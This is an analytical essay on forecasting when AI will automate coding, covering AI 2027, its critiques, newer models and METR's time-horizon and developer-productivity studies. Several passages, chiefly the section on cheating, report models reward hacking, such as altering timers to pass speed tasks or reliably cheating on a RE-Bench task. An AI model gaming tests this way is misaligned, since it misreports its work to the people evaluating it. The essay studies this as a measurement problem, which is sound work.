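### The points in dispute

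Those who rely on coding trends and those who criticise them disagree about nine things:

1. What time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially.
2. Whether time horizon measurements are still accurate enough for forecasting, now that the best models can do most of the original tasks.
3. Whether the slowdown METR measured among developers in early 2025 came from weak tools and inexperience, or from something that better models won't fix.
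4. How much of the code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use.
5. Whether real-world usefulness follows benchmark scores after a fixed delay (the constant-lag model) or falls further and further behind them (the persistent-gap model).
6. Whether training on checkable tasks also improves research taste.
7. How much faster research can get if AI does the coding while people still choose the experiments and computing power stays scarce.
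8. How large the acceleration inside AI companies is, and how much of it AI has caused.
9. Whether the record of past forecasts gives more support to those who expected fast progress or to those who expected delays.

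## How forecasting models turn scores into dates

To get a date from time horizons, a forecaster needs today's horizon, its doubling time, and a threshold: the horizon at which AI could take over an AI company's coding. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, the number of months until it reaches a threshold $H^*$ is

$$t = T \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months. A threshold of one working month (167 hours) is then about two doublings, or 7 months, away. A threshold of ten working years (20,000 hours) is about nine doublings, or 32 months, away. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement could therefore give dates about two years apart because they chose different thresholds.

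Real forecasters have disagreed by about this much. For the models behind *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated how long a task an AI would need to be able to complete to reach the superhuman coder threshold. Lifland's central estimate was ten years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

### AI 2027: extending the horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods, the simpler of which extended METR's trend. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that it was between 2.5 and 9 months.

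Lifland thought that an AI able to complete six-month projects from a company's real workload could probably automate the company's coding. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and their lengths are based on how long they took competent newcomers to the code, not the company's best engineers. He therefore raised the threshold to ten years on METR's scale, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

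They then added about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. A program repeated the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing random values from their ranges, which produced a spread of dates.

At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the central estimates would put Jurkovic's threshold in late 2028 and Lifland's in 2031. But both forecasters' medians from this method fell in 2027, largely because the model included speedups from AI helping with research and a chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without that help. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times, with smaller speedups before that point.

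### AI 2027: benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method. He preferred to estimate how long AI would take to acquire each skill missing from METR's tasks, rather than account for all of them with one very high threshold.

This method starts from RE-Bench, a METR test that gives continuous scores on research engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks, one of them because the model reliably cheated at it. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. A curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

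An AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be useless on a large, badly documented codebase. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

| Gap to cross after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
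| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirtyfold speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program shortened these totals to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

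The forecasters disagree most about work without tests. Jurkovic drew on METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks, which found that AI's success on messy tasks longer than an hour was about seven months behind its success on tidy ones. FutureSearch was more worried. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, and an agent that depends so heavily on a scoring program may do badly without one.

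FutureSearch later explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* why an AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be very far from a superhuman coder in production. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objects more generally that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. One person replied there that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but conceded that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The row for overlooked gaps is an attempt to account for this problem, but nobody has the data to estimate it.

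### Growth that speeds up

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. *AI 2027*'s version made each doubling 10% shorter, so a first doubling of 4.5 months led to a second of about 4.1 and a third of about 3.6. If each doubling is shorter by a fraction α, then *n* doublings take

$$t = T\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

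However large *n* becomes, *t* never exceeds *T*/α. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at that point. Applying the 10% rule to the earlier example, with a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months, gives these waiting times:

| Threshold | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7 months | 7 months |
| Ten working years | 32 months | 22 months |
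| 1,200 working years | 57 months | 29 months |
| Any finite horizon | No upper limit | Less than 36 months |

The assumption matters little for a nearby threshold but a great deal for a distant one, where it also makes the choice of threshold less important.

Lifland gave AXRP two reasons for expecting growth of this kind. He thinks an AI will eventually outperform the best humans at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then be at least 50% at every length, so its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. He also thinks long tasks share many skills, such as noticing mistakes and revising plans. Someone who could complete a 100-year project would need to learn little more to complete a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many separate skills.

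Kokotajlo illustrates the same idea with a graph of work quality against time spent, with one line for an AI and one for a human. Today's AI starts ahead because it knows more, but the human gains more from each extra hour and eventually overtakes it. The AI's horizon is the amount of time at which the lines cross. If AI improves until its line is as steep as the human's, the human never catches up.

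In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist replied that any finite machine has a finite horizon. Chess engines passed human players long ago and have kept improving, but their ratings are finite. The physicist also estimated that an engineer does at most about ten years of uninterrupted coding in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Kokotajlo agreed that a constant doubling time with a lower threshold was a reasonable alternative.

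Part of this dispute is about definitions. METR measures an AI's absolute success rate, not whether it beats a human, so if very long tasks remain harder than short ones even for a superhuman AI, its measured horizon could stay finite. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in a footnote. Even if growth must speed up eventually, forecasters still wouldn't know whether it will do so before AI takes over coding or long afterwards.

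### The critique of AI 2027's models

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous physicist titotal, examined the forecast's code as well as its text. Its most damaging finding was that the superexponential version depended little on METR's data, because the horizon becomes infinite after *T*/α months whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder, with the most likely date in 2026.

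titotal had several other complaints. The 10% figure strongly affected the results, but the program gave it no range of uncertainty. The supposedly exponential version also accelerated, because the program applied AI's help with research to every version. Run backwards, the equation for that help implied that AI progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. A widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model at all.

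The simulation used the forecasters' own ranges for the RE-Bench saturation date and did not directly use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which gave different dates. Fitting the curve also required a guess about the highest possible score. When titotal let the data determine that maximum, the fit suggested that AI had nearly reached it already.

To show that about a dozen data points can't distinguish between very different futures, titotal drew six curves, each with an argument for why it fits METR's results. Depending on the curve and the threshold, superhuman coders arrived within about a year, in ten years, or never. titotal didn't endorse any of the curves, and the exercise doesn't show that *AI 2027*'s dates were too early.

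Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph and agreed that they should perhaps drop the RE-Bench step. They defended their guess about the maximum score, since METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0 and a fit with a maximum of about 0.5 made no sense. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Without the superexponential assumption, they put the chance lower but above 10%.

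They disagreed most about whether to model things for which there is no data. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought leaving out an important factor was worse than guessing at it, and called their forecast the "least bad" available. titotal thought a complicated model must justify each complication with evidence. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third party's assessment, agreed that much of the dispute was about how closely a model must match past data, and found titotal's demands too strict in several places.

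Both positions have some merit, but titotal's is stronger where a guess determines the forecast. A rough estimate of the cost-and-speed gap shifts the forecast by a few months, while the superexponential assumption could make it years earlier. Lifland later told AXRP that they had chosen 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

The original program also made the mistake of assuming that doubling the speed of research doubles the pace of software progress, which ignored that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Lifland corrected this in May 2025 after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The correction moved the horizon method's median 13 months later, a larger measured effect than that of any of his other changes or anything in the public exchange.

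### The AI Futures Model: from calendar time to effective compute

The AI Futures Project announced a replacement for the old models in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The new model links horizons to effective compute instead of to the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. This matters because companies can't keep multiplying their spending and staff at the current rate for long. Horizons will take longer to double if those inputs grow more slowly in the 2030s, and less time if AI speeds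 up research.

The forecast begins with projections of computing power and staff. These determine how much research gets done, and therefore how quickly algorithms improve and effective compute grows. The forecast date for the Automated Coder is when effective compute reaches the level that corresponds to the required horizon. Before then, AI that does part of the coding speeds up research by letting the company run experiments sooner.

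Research taste provides a separate feedback loop. In the model, doubling taste makes each experiment twice as valuable. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on two numbers. The first, *m*, is how many times research taste doubles each time software efficiency doubles. The second, β, is how many times the accumulated stock of research must double for efficiency to double once.

If β is 1 and computing power is fixed, the company must double all the research it has ever done to double software efficiency. If *m* is 1.2, doubling efficiency makes taste about 2.3 times better, so the company finishes the next batch of research faster than the last, even though the batch is twice as large. If *m* is 0.5, taste becomes only 1.4 times better and the next batch takes longer. Progress therefore keeps accelerating when *m* is greater than β.

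The forecasters estimate β from the history of AI progress. For *m*, they ask people in the field how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, then estimate how quickly AI will move through that range by looking at skills where it has already done so. A later revision allowed for the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

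Lifland's confidence in superexponential growth rose from 45% in the *AI 2027* model to about 90% in this one. He described a more careful procedure for choosing how superexponential the growth would be. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, without looking at how his estimates would affect the forecast, and then chose the parameter that best matched them. He also gave some weight to the past trend.

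The result is still extremely sensitive to this choice. Writing for METR, Kwa found that changing one parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The factor is the ratio of the effective compute needed for one doubling of the horizon to that needed for the previous doubling. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, and a lower value gives superexponential growth.

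Forecasts are more sensitive to changes in doubling time when the threshold is distant. Lifland's central estimate for the Automated Coder was a horizon of about 125 years, or 250,000 working hours, which is 12.6 doublings from 40 hours. Suppose effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the wait is 26 months. A factor of 1 gives 45 months, and a factor of 1.1 gives 84. After two doublings, the three paths are a couple of weeks apart, so it would be hard to tell them apart with current data.

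### Kwa's model without a time horizon

Kwa's own model, which he built in about 15 hours and published in February 2026, has 8 parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33. It replaces the horizon with *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log E - \log E_{\text{half}})\big)$$

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR fits to task results, *E* is effective compute, and $E_{\text{half}}$ is the level at which AI can automate half of the tasks. The parameter *v* sets how quickly better models lead to more automation.

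Kwa assumes that the people doing the tasks AI can't do are always the bottleneck. If AI does half the tasks, staff can focus on the other half and finish twice as fast. At 90% automation they are 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times as fast. But the model also includes strong diminishing returns to labour. With a typical value from Kwa's ranges, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.5 times faster if computing power stays the same.

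Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The simulation is most sensitive to *v* and to how quickly software improvements get harder to find. To go from 50% to 99% automation, effective compute must grow about a thousandfold at the fast end of his range for *v*, and about 240 million-fold at the slow end. The simulation starts with effective compute growing about thirteenfold a year. If that pace held, the fast case would take 2.7 years and the slow case 7.5.

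Removing the horizon therefore narrows the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. Kwa's model also avoids some of the assumptions titotal had criticised, since AI never automates every task and growth can become superexponential only if its inputs do. One simplification works in the other direction, because Kwa lets extra computing power compensate for scarce labour more easily than the AI Futures Project does. The model also treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it can't be used to estimate what happens once AI has better taste than any human.

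### Anchoring on uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Its preferred method uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate (uplift − 1).

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. On those numbers, uplift reaches 3 after 5 months, 5 after 10, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. It reaches 20 after about 21 months:

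$$t = 5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21.$$

Changing one estimate at a time shows which ones matter:

| Uplift now | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 40 | 26 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

In the full model, coding automation follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is slightly above 100%, so AI eventually does every coding task. The required uplift is an output of the model rather than an input, and its median is 32. Kokotajlo used 20 in the simple version because AI may do some tasks less efficiently than the model assumes.

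The revenue method works similarly. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If an Automated Coder would bring in ten times today's revenue, it is 15 points away, or about a year at the index's current rate of increase. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the required revenue is another guess. The forecasters adjusted their estimates because they expected revenue growth to slow.

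Each forecaster gives the three methods different weights, and a program combines the results. The forecasters then adjust their combined forecasts by hand. Halstead, for example, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for problems nobody had thought of.

### Why uplift now gets the most weight

The forecasters find an Automated Coder's uplift easier to estimate than its horizon. Lifland's range for the superhuman coder's horizon, for example, was one month to 1,200 years. Errors in the uplift estimate also matter less, since doubling the required uplift from 20 to 40 adds only five months to the forecast in the simple version. The forecasters also expect (uplift − 1) to grow at closer to a constant exponential rate than horizons do.

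This concession covers much of what Kwa and titotal had argued. Even if METR's trend is accurate, it may not give a date, because the date depends heavily on a threshold and a growth pattern that METR's data can't determine. The combined forecast still gives time horizons some weight.

Using uplift moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the forecast to the beginning. In the table, replacing a current uplift of 2 with 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, delays the Automated Coder by almost two years. One advantage is that researchers can in principle measure today's uplift, but they can't observe the horizon of an AI that doesn't exist yet. In practice, the forecasters rely partly on staff surveys and colleagues' impressions. Lifland also looked at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift estimates, which makes it harder to rule out that he chose them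 to fit a date he already found plausible.

The uplift trend is also much shorter than METR's horizon trend, which goes back to models from 2019. AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so Kwa concluded that testing his model on earlier years probably wasn't feasible.

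## How sound the time-horizon measurements are

METR's horizon series is longer, but METR has changed the test twice since March 2025, and the measured growth rate has changed with it.

Some measurement errors affect forecasts much more than others. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct and forecasts shift by only a few months. If only the times for the longest tasks are too long, the newest models' horizons are too high while the older models' are correct, so growth has been slower than METR's chart shows. Errors that affect individual models at random only scatter the points around the trend line.

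### Three versions of the trend

The original 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 196 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 162 to 223 days. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
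| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR reused its old results for models from before 2023, so the figures since 2019 are not a real comparison of the two versions of the test. The later figures show faster growth on the new test because its estimates are lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Between the earlier GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old test and 6.5 times on the new one.

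The models were the same, so the extra growth came from the test. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time since 2023 is within the old version's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the result might change with a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same.

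The choice of tasks can bias the trend, and nobody knows in which direction, because there is no agreed list of the tasks an AI company needs done. Changes to the testing software matter less. When METR ran its original tasks on the old and new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR attributes only a small share of the revisions in its horizon estimates to the new software.

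Other evidence suggests that progress really has sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, but it had only about a year of data there from before reasoning models.

The trend was next updated when Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

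The November result, a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), falls between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1. It is consistent with the fast pace METR had already measured and doesn't show that growth has sped up again. A 3.6-month doubling time means tenfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Tasks that the best models usually failed were easy to find when those models had horizons of an hour. By early 2026 they were difficult to find, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

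METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the interval covers about 13 months of progress.

The interval extends much further up than down because a high horizon is ruled out by a model's failures, and Opus 4.6 had few. According to Cotra, it failed every attempt at only five of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours and reliably solved four. The successes make a horizon of two hours very unlikely, but the remaining tasks are too few to show whether the horizon is 15 hours or 50.

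Running the same tasks more often adds little precision. METR gives each model six attempts at every task, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at six different tasks. METR accounts for this by resampling whole tasks and groups of related tasks when it calculates confidence intervals, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

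Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. Under the original version, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. After METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks. In May 2026, when it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

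A shortage of long tasks mostly makes the estimate for any one model imprecise. It can also bias the trend, because recent models are all tested on the same few long tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, the measured horizons of all recent models will be too high, and adding more models won't average out the error.

### Human times that nobody measured

METR lacked usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks because nobody had completed them or too few people had succeeded. It used experts' estimates instead, including for 26 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. METR is therefore least certain about the lengths of the tasks that matter most for measuring today's models.

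Suppose the experts overestimated how long the long tasks take, and Opus 4.5's true horizon is half of METR's figure, while GPT-4's is correct. The number of doublings between the two models falls from 6.5 to 5.5. If the rest of the trend shifts in proportion, the doubling time since 2023 rises from 131 days to about 155. That is a noticeable error, but the horizon would still be growing faster than in the original trend, which had a doubling time of seven months.

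In ErnestScribbler's recalculation, errors in the human times had little effect on the doubling time. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, so most of the uncertainty comes from other sources.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that remains untested. Those engineers would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would then be too low, and growth would have been faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

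METR thinks its task times are probably too long, because they come from newcomers to each project rather than employees who know the code. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. If familiarity saves the same share of time on tasks of every length, using newcomers' times inflates the horizons but doesn't affect their growth rate. If it saves a larger share on long projects, as seems plausible, the growth rate is inflated too.

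### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a task without doing it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and change the scores where necessary.

It isn't obvious how METR should score an attempt in which the model cheated. METR can count it as a failure, although the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. It can also leave the attempt out, or accept the passing score, which credits the model with work it didn't do.

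Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks. It passes 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Suppose also that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. If cheating counts as failure, the odds at eight hours are 60 to 40 and the horizon is 12 hours. If the cheating attempts are left out, the odds are 60 to 20 and the horizon is 24 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 80 to 20 and the horizon is 32 hours.

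The effect can be much larger on a nearly saturated test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts its cheating. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or roughly 17 months of progress at the current pace. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable.

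Cheating biases the slope of the trend if newer models cheat more or hide it better, because the error then grows over time. If all models cheated equally often, it would mainly affect the trend's level. Counting every detected case as a failure is the cautious way to estimate what models can do without cheating, but it doesn't correct for cheating that reviewers miss.

### The distance between 50% and 80%

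GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR's report as cited by the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon was thus 5.5 times as long, a difference of about 2.5 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, someone who needs 80% reliability would have to wait about nine months longer than someone who needs 50% for a model that can handle tasks of a given length.

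A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is also an average across tasks, so its rate on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who could tell these groups apart in advance would find the model much more useful than the 50% average suggests.

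METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the gap between them shifts forecasts without changing the slope. However, the 80% trend adds little independent evidence, since each model's two horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR estimates the curve's steepness separately for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all models the same steepness predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. If the steepness is the same, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must grow at the same rate.

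### When a longer task isn't a harder one

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by reanalysing METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that difficulty not fall as human time rose.

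The fuller version used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty based on which models had solved it. The researchers checked their methods by dividing METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitting the curves to four groups at a time and predicting results on the fifth. Both the simple and fuller versions predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

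The fitted curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A small gain in ability can move a model across most of this range, increasing its horizon several-fold.

The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals, but their estimates for the strongest models nearly match METR's. The flat stretch therefore doesn't undermine estimates of today's horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. It does make trends that begin in 2023 less certain, because GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, where human time is least informative about difficulty.

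An earlier analysis, *BRIDGE* (2026), fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that human completion time explained 81% of the variation in their difficulty for AI. That result is compatible with the flat stretch, which covers only about four of the almost 17 doublings between a one-second task and a 30-hour task. A straight line can therefore fit well overall and still be wrong in that stretch.

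The greater risk is extending the trend line to tasks longer than METR has tested. Suppose AI ability keeps improving at the rate that has recently doubled horizons every four months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about two doublings, or eight months. But if each doubling beyond 40 hours adds twice as much difficulty as earlier doublings did, the same increase in horizon takes 16 months. If each adds half as much, it takes four months. METR's chart would then show growth slowing down or speeding up, even though AI ability was improving at a constant rate.

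Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to assume that new, longer tasks would continue the straight line. Cotra gives a reason the curve might flatten. Someone debugging a failing test can't hand each line to a different person, because every step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and most projects that take years of work consist of many shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and split up larger projects well, they might make progress on projects of almost any size.

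Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully split into short tasks, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But the possibility makes very long time horizons hard to interpret. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and the longer a software project is, the harder it is to tell whether it is one long task or many short ones. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring how many days a large team would need, instead of how long one person would.

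Another option is to plot ability directly and leave out human time. Nguyen and Fithian did this, and their rescaled ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring general ability at software tasks, with hours as an approximate label. That makes the steady rise on METR's chart more credible than the number of hours attached to each model. But forecasters who want to know when AI will be able to do a month of work still need the hours, because ability scores aren't measured in units of time.

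## What the developer slowdown studies show

METR's developer trials test whether AI helps developers finish their ordinary work sooner, whereas time horizons describe what AI can do alone on prepared tasks. The first trial, in early 2025, found that AI slowed developers down.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on these projects for an average of five years. The average project was about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

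Each developer listed real bugs, feature requests and other jobs, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked, or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, sent finished work to other developers for review, and reported how long they had spent on each task before and after the review.

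The developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or completed changes don't have this protection, since AI can inflate both counts.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without it. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but by the developers' own predictions those tasks were also slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

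$$\log T = \alpha + \beta\,A + \delta \log F$$

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the time the developer predicted the task would take without AI. The effect of AI on completion time is $e^{\beta}-1$. *β* was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

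Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen.

### The explanations METR tested

The researchers examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism, since people who think a tool is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't. Another was that the developers knew their projects very well. They slowed down more on familiar kinds of task, and said AI helped most with things they had never done before, such as a new type of test.

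The remaining three factors concern the AI. It performed worse in large, complicated codebases. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one wasted at least an hour on its attempts before starting again by hand. Finally, it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to support older software.

The evidence on the other 15 was mixed or pointed against them.

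| Possible explanation | What the researchers found | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI too much because of the trial | Some developers reported this, but others slowed down about as much | Unclear |
| Unusual tasks | Normal work, but in smaller pieces | Unclear |
| Doing more than the task required | 47% more code per predicted hour with AI, which could be chance; developers who reported doing extra slowed down less | Unclear |
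| Order of tasks | Developers chose the order; none reported a bias | Unclear |
| Preferring ease to speed | Mixed reports; 69% kept using Cursor afterwards | Unclear |
| Worse first drafts | 15 minutes of work after review with AI and 9 without, which could be chance | Unclear |
| Little skill with AI tools | Earlier Cursor users slowed down too, but the one developer with over 50 hours' experience sped up | Unclear |
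| Waiting for AI | About 4% of working time | Unclear |
| Not getting the most out of the models | Nobody tried heavier use, such as choosing the best of many attempts | Unclear |
| An unfamiliar code editor | 24% slowdown among developers who used similar editors throughout | Unlikely |
| Ignoring the coin flip | AI used in 3 of 54 recordings where the rules barred it | Unlikely |
| Unfinished tasks | 21% slowdown among developers who left none unfinished | Unlikely |
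| Errors in the reported times | Similar slowdown when timed from screen recordings | Unlikely |
| The statistical method | Similar slowdown with four other methods | Unlikely |
| Outdated models | Mostly leading models at the time | Unlikely |

Becker and colleagues warn that 246 tasks are too few to be confident about any single factor. Of the five they favoured, some may matter less as models improve, while others may persist. Better models should be more reliable and cope better with large codebases. But a maintainer with five years' experience will still know things about the project that nobody has written down, and might remain hard to help for longer.

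The researchers also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the main part of a task right on some of these projects, though it usually left out documentation or important tests. They thought AI might soon speed up the same developers if progress continued.

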